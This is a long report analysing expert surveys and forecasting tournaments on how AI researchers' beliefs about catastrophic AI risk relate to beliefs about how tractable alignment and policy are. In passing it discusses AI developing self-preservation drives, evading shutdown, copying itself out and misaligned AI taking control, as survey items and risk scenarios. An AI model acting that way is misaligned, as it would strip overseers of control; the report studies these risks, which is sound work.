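| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
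| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster the view of AI as a "controllable tool". People in the opposing cluster expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Preferences about building AGI fit the same pattern. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it.

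If we measure tractability by whether respondents believe people can always switch AI off, it correlates negatively with severity. But this measures only how easy respondents think the problem is. The two answers also partly reflect the same judgement, since this belief is a reason to think the risk is small.

Responses to the statement about wasted time, a proxy for how much respondents value safety work, show a different pattern. Industry respondents doubted the risk most but were the least inclined to dismiss safety work. Safety researchers, by far the most worried group, fell between industry respondents and academics. On this measure, the group averages show no consistent relationship between worry about AI and faith in efforts to make it safer.

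The groups are too small to support much more than that. According to Field, 9% of the sample were safety researchers, which would be ten people out of 111. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, for example), and all nine industry averages are multiples of 1/14. The averages therefore almost certainly come from seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. With groups of that size, the two-point gap between them on whether the risk is overstated is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between industry and academics on wasted time is only 0.43, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in five.

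The wording adds to the doubt, because a respondent can think that safety work slows progress without thinking it wastes time, or the reverse. People in industry may also have taken "safety work" to mean routine work to make products reliable, which is useful to a company whether or not AI threatens humanity.

Agreement that catastrophic risks are "overstated" is also an imperfect measure of how severe respondents think the risks are, because it depends on which claims they have heard. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and has just read Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% could reasonably agree with both statements.

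Many of the sceptics may not have a view about alignment. Academics and people in industry mostly doubted that existing methods can produce AGI, while the safety researchers leaned towards thinking they can. A person who expects no AGI for a long time can give a low severity estimate without having a view on how hard alignment is or whether it is worth funding. Where people disagree about the risk mainly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, their beliefs about severity and tractability are likely to be only weakly correlated.

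### Whether sceptics just know less

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with alignment research than from disagreement with it. If so, the correlation between severity and tractability ratings among AI researchers in general might mean little, because many of them would have barely heard of the problem they were rating.

Many respondents were unfamiliar with the field's vocabulary. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.

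The evidence that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism is weaker. It starts from the correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, but the few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of that. They presumably know the term well, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated. If they averaged 3.5 on the survey's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference within any profession.

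Another of Field's results holds up somewhat better. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% (roughly four of 26) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. The seven safety researchers gave an average score of 1.29, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were in the familiar group, removing them would leave four out of 19, or 21%. That is still about half of 41%, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

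In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and then asked for the ratings again. Three were warnings about advanced technology by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell, whose essay was the source of AI Impacts' alignment questions. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. If sceptics simply hadn't seen the arguments, the warnings should have changed some minds. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they reacted similarly to all four texts. This is only weak evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main cause, because just 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and respondents could learn only so much about the field from a few minutes with an essay.

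The AI Impacts results also suggest that knowledge plays a modest role. Respondents who had thought more about AI's risks tended to give higher probabilities of a very bad outcome, but the typical answer among those who had hardly thought about the risks was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

Sceptics can argue in turn that worried people know less about AI. In Field's sample, the most worried people were slightly less familiar with machine learning. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much of people's concern about future AI risks comes from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Neither survey shows that more knowledge would bring the two sides' views closer together.

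### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London did not ask respondents for probabilities. In mid-2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 completed responses for analysis. They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the responses kept for analysis.

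Respondents answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common categories of answer were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. On a separate question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

The team's own summary, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the survey suggests they are not. That conclusion is too strong. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median from AI Impacts, may still name misinformation as their main worry because they can already see it happening, so the two sets of results are compatible. The 3.4% figure also leaves out related categories. Adding alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment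 (1.0%) would raise it to as much as 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category.

The survey has no question about whether alignment research would help, but one item is loosely related to political tractability. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable presumably doubts that a permanent ban could work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

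With this stand-in, severity and political tractability are negatively correlated, because people who think AGI can't be stopped are more likely to fear it. The correlation is only about 0.1, since so few people in either group named that worry. Beliefs about the technology, rather than about politics, could also produce the whole pattern, because a researcher who thinks AGI is technically impossible will deny that it is inevitable and see no reason to fear it. The respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which would be surprising if most of them were frightened people who had given up on stopping it.

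The survey does support one of Field's findings with a much larger sample. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But they were about as likely as others to say that most people don't understand those risks, so calling them dismissive would be too simple.

O'Donovan and colleagues also discuss a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard. In that survey, 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Benefits aren't the same as tractability, but the result shows that a large share of experts can see AI as very dangerous without being negative about everything else to do with it.

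### Support for slowing down

Support for slowing AI may have grown since these surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% chose a faster one. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show whether opinion changed, though a rise in support would be unsurprising after the events of 2026.

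Neither result measures political tractability. In 2023 respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which presupposes an international agreement that many people think is unattainable. Likewise, a researcher can favour stopping frontier development in 2026 while expecting that governments won't stop it.

Support for a slowdown is even weaker evidence of someone's views on technical tractability, since people who disagree as much about alignment research as Greenblatt and Yampolskiy could both favour one.

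## Surveys of AI safety specialists

Safety specialists have usually thought about both how dangerous AI is and what anyone can do about it. Some surveys of them include questions much closer to tractability than those in AI Impacts' surveys of the wider field. But specialists chose to work on the problem, and that choice alone tends to lower the correlation between their beliefs about severity and tractability. The samples are also small, and the largest has about 125 people.

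### Bensinger's two questions

Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI and several other organisations, and 44 replied. How likely was it that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been

- because humanity did too little technical AI safety research?
- because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended?

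According to a note, the research question meant a comparison with a world that made a huge effort, such as one where ten thousand well-managed top researchers got the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before anyone built AGI. The answer to the research question is therefore roughly the risk that such an effort would remove, and the answer to the misalignment question is roughly the whole risk from misaligned AI. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the share of that risk that research could remove, a rough measure of technical tractability. Someone who answered 20% to the research question and 40% to the misalignment question apparently thought research on this scale would remove half of the risk.

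The ratio measures the most that research could achieve, not the value of adding another hundred researchers. Someone could think ten thousand people would solve alignment in 200 years and still expect a hundred more researchers to make no difference in the ten years available.

The average answers differed greatly by employer.

| Respondents | Research question (mean) | Misalignment question (mean) | Ratio of the means |
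|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 0.88 |
| Other named employers (22 people) | 19% | 28% | 0.67 |
| Everyone | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

On these figures, the organisation most worried about AI risk also expected research to reduce it the most. Subtracting one answer from the other gives the risk that would remain after the enormous effort, which is about 10% for the MIRI group and 9% for the others. The groups therefore nearly agreed about the remaining risk, despite disagreeing sharply about the actual risk. On the logistic curve, the MIRI respondents expected the effort to divide the odds of catastrophe by about 36, while the others expected it to divide them by about 4. That difference is large enough to outweigh the curve's usual pattern, in which the same effort removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher.

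But five people is a very small sample, and the medians don't fit this interpretation. MIRI's median was 80% for the research question and 70% for the misalignment question, so subtracting the first from the second would give a negative risk.

### What the individual answers look like

Bensinger also published the anonymised answers. The write-up itself gives exact figures for 27 of the 43 people who answered with single numbers, mostly because they left comments. Their average answers, 30% and 42%, are close to those of the whole sample. Among these 27, the correlation between the misalignment answer and the ratio is −0.30 (calculated for this report). The true value could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and +0.1. Removing one person with an unusual ratio of 2 weakens the correlation to −0.18.

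Even that weak correlation may be partly an artefact. The misalignment answer is also the denominator of the tractability ratio, so anyone who carelessly overstates it gets a higher severity score and a lower tractability score. The success curve also predicts a negative correlation, even among unbiased respondents.

The most worried respondents were also divided over how much research could help, which the correlation does not show. Of the 27 respondents, 13 put the risk from misalignment at 50% or more. Eight of those had ratios above 0.7, so they thought research could remove most of the danger, and the other five had ratios of 0.4 or less. The nine respondents who put the risk below 25% all had ratios of at least two-thirds.

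Most of the comments from people with low ratios don't sound like Yampolskiy. One respondent, who answered 20% and 50%, considered deployment very important but didn't count it as technical research. Another, at 20% and 90%, thought that technical research was necessary but that the world also needed a major effort on a much broader range of work. A respondent at 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, competition might put anyone who paid for safety at a disadvantage, and alignment might be impossible. Only the third reason is about the difficulty of the technical problem, so a low ratio can mean that someone expects political failure even if they think the research will succeed.

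Small differences in interpretation also changed the ratio greatly. A respondent who gave 10% and 50% would have lowered the 50% to about 15% on a narrower reading of the misalignment question, raising the ratio from 0.2 to 0.67. Another answered 15% and 30%, assuming the researchers would hand over a blueprint for someone else to build. If the researchers had been building the AGI themselves, the two answers would have been about equal. The respondent with the ratio of 2 reasoned that such a vast research effort might also fix failures of international coordination.

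Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, warned that respondents might have shifted their answers towards the survey author's known pessimism. Even with any such bias, the answers were less pessimistic than Bensinger had forecast. In 2017 Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In the survey, 58% of the researchers from those organisations answered the research question with a figure above 10%.

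### What specialists think their own field achieves

A slightly earlier survey used a more realistic amount of effort. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports responses from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Most of the published results concern which kinds of catastrophe are most likely, but one of the organisers separately posted the answers to two questions relevant to tractability in a forum comment.

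Respondents gave an average probability of 23% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe at some point, with a median of 10%. They also estimated the probability if people associated with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality (movements that supplied much of the field's early money and staff) put no more money or work into AI safety and governance. The average then rose to 32% and the median to 25%. On average, respondents therefore expected this community's future work to reduce the risk by nine percentage points, or a little over a quarter of what it would be without that work.

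This is one of the few cases where experts have quantified what actual safety work will achieve, and it covers politics as well as research. Respondents were judging everything the community would do from then on, so their answers don't measure the effect of extra effort. The 23% estimate also already includes the expected effect of this work, so expecting the work to achieve more would lower a respondent's risk estimate and push the correlation downwards. Comparing each respondent's estimate of the risk without the work to the share they thought the work would remove would avoid that problem, but it requires individual answers, which Clarke and colleagues left out of the shortened results they released.

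Their other findings suggest why specialists might disagree about tractability even if they agreed about alignment. The median respondent assigned only half of the probability of an AI catastrophe to scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, and the rest to war, deliberate misuse and various unlisted scenarios. By that estimate, completely solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place. Respondents were also very unsure of these estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

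The average of 23% is well below the 40% in Bensinger's survey, which was done less than a year later, even though Bensinger's misalignment question covered fewer kinds of catastrophe. One reason may be that MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only one of 43 in the earlier one. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

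### Whether alignment research is on track

In 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Asked whether current research is on track to solve alignment before anyone builds AGI, respondents most often chose "somewhat disagree". More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes these two results as a natural pair.

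If we treat support for a pause as a proxy for believing the risk is severe, and agreement that research is on track as a proxy for believing alignment is tractable, AE Studio's remark amounts to a guess that the two beliefs are negatively correlated. The guess may well be right, but two majorities in the same sample needn't consist of the same people. Anyone could check using the public anonymised data, but we found no published calculation.

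"On track" is also an awkward measure of tractability, because it combines how hard alignment is with how many people are working on it and how much time they have. Researchers might disagree with the statement because they think the field has too few people, and so expect extra effort to help a lot, or because they think alignment is impossible and extra effort would achieve nothing. AE Studio concluded that funders should back neglected approaches, which follows only if most of those who disagreed think more effort would help. The company pursues neglected approaches itself, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

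There is some evidence that many AI safety specialists were hopeful about alignment. Survey respondents said whether they expected significant progress on alignment before AGI, and guessed how the rest of the community would answer. The community was clearly more optimistic than its members had guessed. Someone can consistently expect the field to make a lot of progress and still not finish in time. The result is a reason not to rely on specialists' impressions of what people worried about AI risk typically think about tractability.

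One reader, who had abandoned the questionnaire partway through, objected that its length would have made busy, senior people quit too, leaving a sample of juniors. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a funded researcher with 18 months' experience is still fairly junior. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field.

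We found no poll from 2025 or 2026 that repeated the question for alignment research as a whole, though one may exist. The nearest is in *what is the alignment community thinking*, by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. CaML asked only whether work on "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale, was on track. Of 73 people who voted on a public forum, three agreed that it was. A separate panel of 14 researchers leaned towards thinking that s-risk work wasn't on track, but that additional work on it was more important than additional work on existential risk. The panel's views are a small example of people favouring more work on a problem *because* it is going badly. However, the panel is a poor guide to the field, since about half of its members seem to work mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering.

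### What the field's leaders wanted in 2026

The most recent survey comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 let them publish their answers.

To measure severity, the survey had respondents estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment includes. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of human had disappeared.

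Respondents then rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was −0.14 for misaligned AI taking over and +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. When respondents could choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US–China relations ranked highest.

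The group put the risk of a permanent disaster at one in four, yet leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger most associated with the field. If this was because they doubted that more technical work would achieve much, it is evidence that experts can believe both that the risk is severe and that technical tractability is low. Some attendees wrote memos consistent with this explanation, questioning whether using AI to automate alignment research is a real plan or just building superintelligence and hoping for the best.

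However, respondents could have wanted the same thing because misaligned AI already gets most of the attention. One wrote that all of the problems deserved much more support, and that the answers mainly reflected which seemed most neglected. Such a respondent might give alignment research a low score even while thinking it works very well. There was also broad agreement in the memos that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money, so "more resources" poorly describes what technical research needs.

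The question was ambiguous because, as a commenter pointed out, it didn't say whether the total budget was fixed. Respondents who assumed a growing budget could mark everything up, whereas those who assumed a fixed one had to mark something down, and the largest existing programme was the obvious candidate. A mixture of the two readings could easily produce an average as close to zero as −0.14.

The preference for political work is no easier to interpret, because a respondent can strongly prefer it while considering it hard to achieve. One respondent wanted much more effort on slowing or pausing AI and "completely" agreed that this would be very difficult, but thought the difficulty was offset by how fragile the alternatives looked.

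### How AGI timelines complicate the picture

The organisers did report one correlation with severity. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates (*r* = −0.25 between the expected year and the risk). With 59 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.48 to just above zero.

People who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for addressing misaligned AI, and those who gave a later date leaned clearly towards fewer. This counts somewhat against low tractability as the explanation for the −0.14. Research has less time to succeed if AGI comes soon, so people with short timelines should be the most pessimistic about it, yet they wanted more resources. Neglect could explain the pattern, because people will do less work on the problem before AGI arrives if it is close, and on Cotton-Barratt's model each extra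 year of research is then worth more.

The two findings don't show that people who gave higher risks wanted more resources for misaligned AI, because two correlations don't establish the direction of a third unless both are very strong. Even if the correlation between later timelines and support for those resources were −0.5, twice as strong as the link between timelines and risk, the correlation between risk and support could be anything from −0.71 to +0.96. The organisers could calculate it directly, since they have both answers from the same 59 people, but their published breakdown uses timelines instead of risk.

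### Who was at the summit

The survey's critics were more concerned with who had attended. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, sent them memos by prominent people who held those views, polled them, and presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think. Several widely read memos had argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, which then ranked highest in the survey. The critic guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

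An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some of the highlighted ones did worse than others. Many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Disagreement about how the field was using its resources had also helped prompt the survey, so many attendees would already have had opinions.

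This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the memos planted the answers, but it doesn't address who attended. Another commenter named five clusters of opinion that the critic's description left out, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about half of these were decently represented. Gaps in attendance matter more for a correlation than for an average. People close to MIRI or the pause campaign often think the risk is very severe and have little hope for technical work under current conditions, while academics tend to be much less worried. With too few people from either end of this range, the sample could show a weak correlation, or none, even if the correlation across the whole field was strong.

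### Which research areas seem important and tractable

None of these surveys asked what a stated amount of extra money would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did, although for individual research areas rather than for AI risk as a whole. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so, giving scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to two statements about each area:

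- *Importance*: solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on those challenges.

The results table covers the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question. Across those areas, average importance and average tractability have a correlation of 0.51, calculated for this report from the published table. Removing the three lowest-ranked areas lowers the correlation only to 0.44, so a few extreme cases don't account for it. It rises to 0.73 for the 32 areas that at least seven people rated on both questions, as we would expect if random variation in the smaller groups of raters were obscuring a stronger correlation.

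Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored high on both importance and tractability. Tests of whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons averaged 4.67 and 4.33 respectively. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn scored low on both, and the study of the "loss landscape" (roughly, how a network's error varies with its parameters) averaged 2.00 and 2.33.

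Some areas break the pattern.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Retrieval-augmented pre-training | 2.60 | 3.75 |
| Limits of transformers | 2.33 | 3.67 |

The first three are about securing AI systems and the computers they run on. Retrieval-augmented pre-training lets a model look things up while it learns, and transformers are the type of network behind most language models. A problem with a low tractability score in this survey may still be solvable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the important areas with low scores, most of them in security, probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and they recommend more than $10 million in funding for such work. If the question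 had offered $500 million, access control might have scored well and the correlation might have been different.

### Why this is not a correlation between experts

The 0.51 correlation is across research areas, not people. The correlation across experts could have the opposite sign, as with the invented ratings at the start of this report.

"Importance" here means the amount of risk that a solution would remove, which isn't the same as severity either. An area can concern a severe danger and still score low because a solution wouldn't help much. The threshold of 100 deaths is also far below extinction, so someone who thinks p(doom) is negligible could still give cybersecurity a 5.

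Many of the averages are unreliable because they come from so few raters. For 29 of the 76 areas, the importance score comes from three or four people, and for only nine does it come from more than ten. Different people also rated different areas. If a few generous raters happened to cover evaluations and a few harsh ones covered theory, that difference alone would make the two scores rise and fall together.

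The way O'Brien and colleagues recruited respondents adds to this problem. They started with lead authors on each area's main papers and encouraged everyone to rate only the areas they knew. Researchers may well think their own subject is both vital and ready for more money, and this halo effect would raise the correlation. Nearly every respondent (52 of 53) gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales, which isn't surprising when people could rate their own specialities. The choice of areas might have lowered the correlation. Researchers rarely build a field around something that seems both useless and impossible, so the list probably omits many areas that would have scored very low on both scales and strengthened the correlation.

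O'Brien and colleagues rank the areas by multiplying average importance by average tractability. This doesn't show whether the experts who think an area matters also think money would help. Twelve experts rated research on verifiable and robust AI architectures, the area with the most disagreement, which averaged 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. The variances were 2.63 and 2.97, or 60% and 68% of what they would be if half of the raters had chosen 1 and the other half 5. The same experts might have given high scores to both questions, or those who thought the work vital might have thought $10 million would achieve nothing. The published averages are compatible with both patterns, and only the individual ratings could show which is right.

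## Forecasting tournaments and step-by-step risk estimates

Forecasting studies ask people to explain their numbers and defend them to others, which makes it easier to see whether someone's belief about risk depends on their belief about alignment. The two most useful studies come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Neither measured tractability in the sense of what a given amount of extra effort would achieve, so this section uses as stand-ins the chance that someone solves alignment by 2030, the chance of various policies, and people's arguments about whether society will respond in time.

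### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants forecast the risk of catastrophe and extinction from several causes, wrote down their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

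The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. (The institute's research director recalled the AI extinction figures as 6% and 1% in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes.) Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

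People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* calls these estimates "highly correlated", though it gives no coefficient. Believing that alignment is hard can explain why someone fears AI, but gives them hardly any reason to expect a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. If the same people worry more about both, at least part of their worry about AI probably comes from a more general outlook. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that this outlook might be a belief about how fragile the world is, or how well regulators generally respond to danger.

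The size of the gap between the groups fits this explanation. The institute found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI when it measured the gap in percentage points. But according to a comment on the institute's announcement, the median estimates for extinction from nuclear war were 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio of 7.4, compared with 7.9 for AI.

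What this implies for tractability depends on the general outlook. Someone who thinks governments usually fail to deal with dangers will give a high risk estimate and have little hope for treaties, which makes the correlation between severity and political tractability negative. But some people may just use larger numbers for unlikely events. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, and gave them examples of very rare events, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. The effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities. But if it exists at all, people who give large numbers for the risk may also give large numbers for how much research would reduce it, which would make the correlation look more positive than it is.

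The participants' record so far doesn't show whose outlook is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

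### Pairing worried forecasters with sceptical ones

One explanation for the stalemate was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly with each other. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this group.

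Participants debated online and met someone from the other camp for a video call every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, both camps could describe the other's arguments well. Yet the concerned group's median risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting a million years, but not a future in which people survive without power.)

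The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk. The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The narrowing would come mainly from a reassuring answer, which would make the concerned forecasters less worried. An alarming answer would widen the gap to about 30 points.

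Several of the other questions were about alignment or policy, and these come closest to measuring tractability.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it doesn't: concerned | Risk if it doesn't: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% | 23.8% | 0.10% |
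| International pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% | 21.8% | 0.10% |
| AI safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 0.10% | 22.2% | 0.12% |
| US law requiring tests before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 36% | 50% | 18% | 0.10% | 27.8% | 0.14% |

Each figure is a separate median, so no row describes one person's beliefs.

Both camps' median forecast gave a 5% chance of a solution to alignment by 2030, even though their initial risk estimates differed by a factor of 250. The group medians therefore show no correlation between severity and tractability if tractability means the chance of a solution by then, but they do if it means how much a solution would reduce the risk. If alignment were solved, the concerned forecasters' median risk estimate would drop from 23.8% to 2%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change.

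That doesn't mean the sceptics were pessimistic about alignment. Several of them listed humanity's ability to solve alignment and control problems among the best reasons for a low estimate of the risk. They also expected humanity to have much longer to solve these problems, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. A sceptic could therefore think a solution is unlikely by 2030 but very likely by the time it is needed. The question's wording may also have lowered the sceptics' forecasts, because experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether a solution counted.

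For policy, the answer again depends on whether the fall in risk is measured in percentage points or as a share of each group's estimate. AI regulation would go with a fall of almost ten percentage points in the concerned group's median, but only 0.04 points in the sceptics'. As shares, the falls are much closer, at 35% and 29%. For the AI safety body, they are 23% and 17%. These shares are rough because the sceptics' medians are so small, but they suggest that two groups can disagree enormously about the size of the risk and still have fairly similar views about the proportion of it that would disappear if governments acted.

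These differences don't cleanly estimate what a policy would cause, because most participants seem to have considered everything they would learn from the event. New regulation, for instance, might make AI safer, but it might also mean that something frightening had happened first. Recruiting people from opposite ends of the range and leaving out experts with middling views also exaggerates the differences between the two groups.

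The most informative question for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted well-known alignment researchers. If people take their views on both severity and tractability from the same colleagues, the two will correlate across the field even when few people have inferred one from the other.

### Whether society will respond in time

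In their written arguments, the camps did disagree about how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as one of four main disagreements, along with how soon AI will become powerful enough, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to killing everyone, and how hard killing everyone would be. The sceptics expected testing, guardrails and regulation to tighten as AI became more dangerous. One of them, under the alias James, compared humanity to an immune system. The concerned participants pointed to the weak response to climate change and to how close the world has come to nuclear war, and argued that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

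The pattern is different for specific policies, where the concerned group gave a higher chance than the sceptics to three of the four in the table, including 80% against 10% for compulsory testing. The sceptics probably saw less danger coming before 2030, and so less for governments to respond to. Over the longer term, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group, although high costs as well as political decisions could explain the limited deployment. So belief in severe risk correlates negatively with confidence that society will respond adequately when it has to, but mostly positively with the expectation of new rules soon.

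James also described a "warning paradox". His risk forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried people work on the problem. He noticed that this made him more confident in the researchers' progress than they were, and wondered whether that was wise. His account describes a negative correlation between severity and technical tractability, which arises because he is counting on other people's efforts.

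The same part-whole link appeared within individual forecasts when the concerned participants changed their estimates. Six of the 11 lowered theirs, and three of those six cited how governments and the public had reacted to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now looked more likely.

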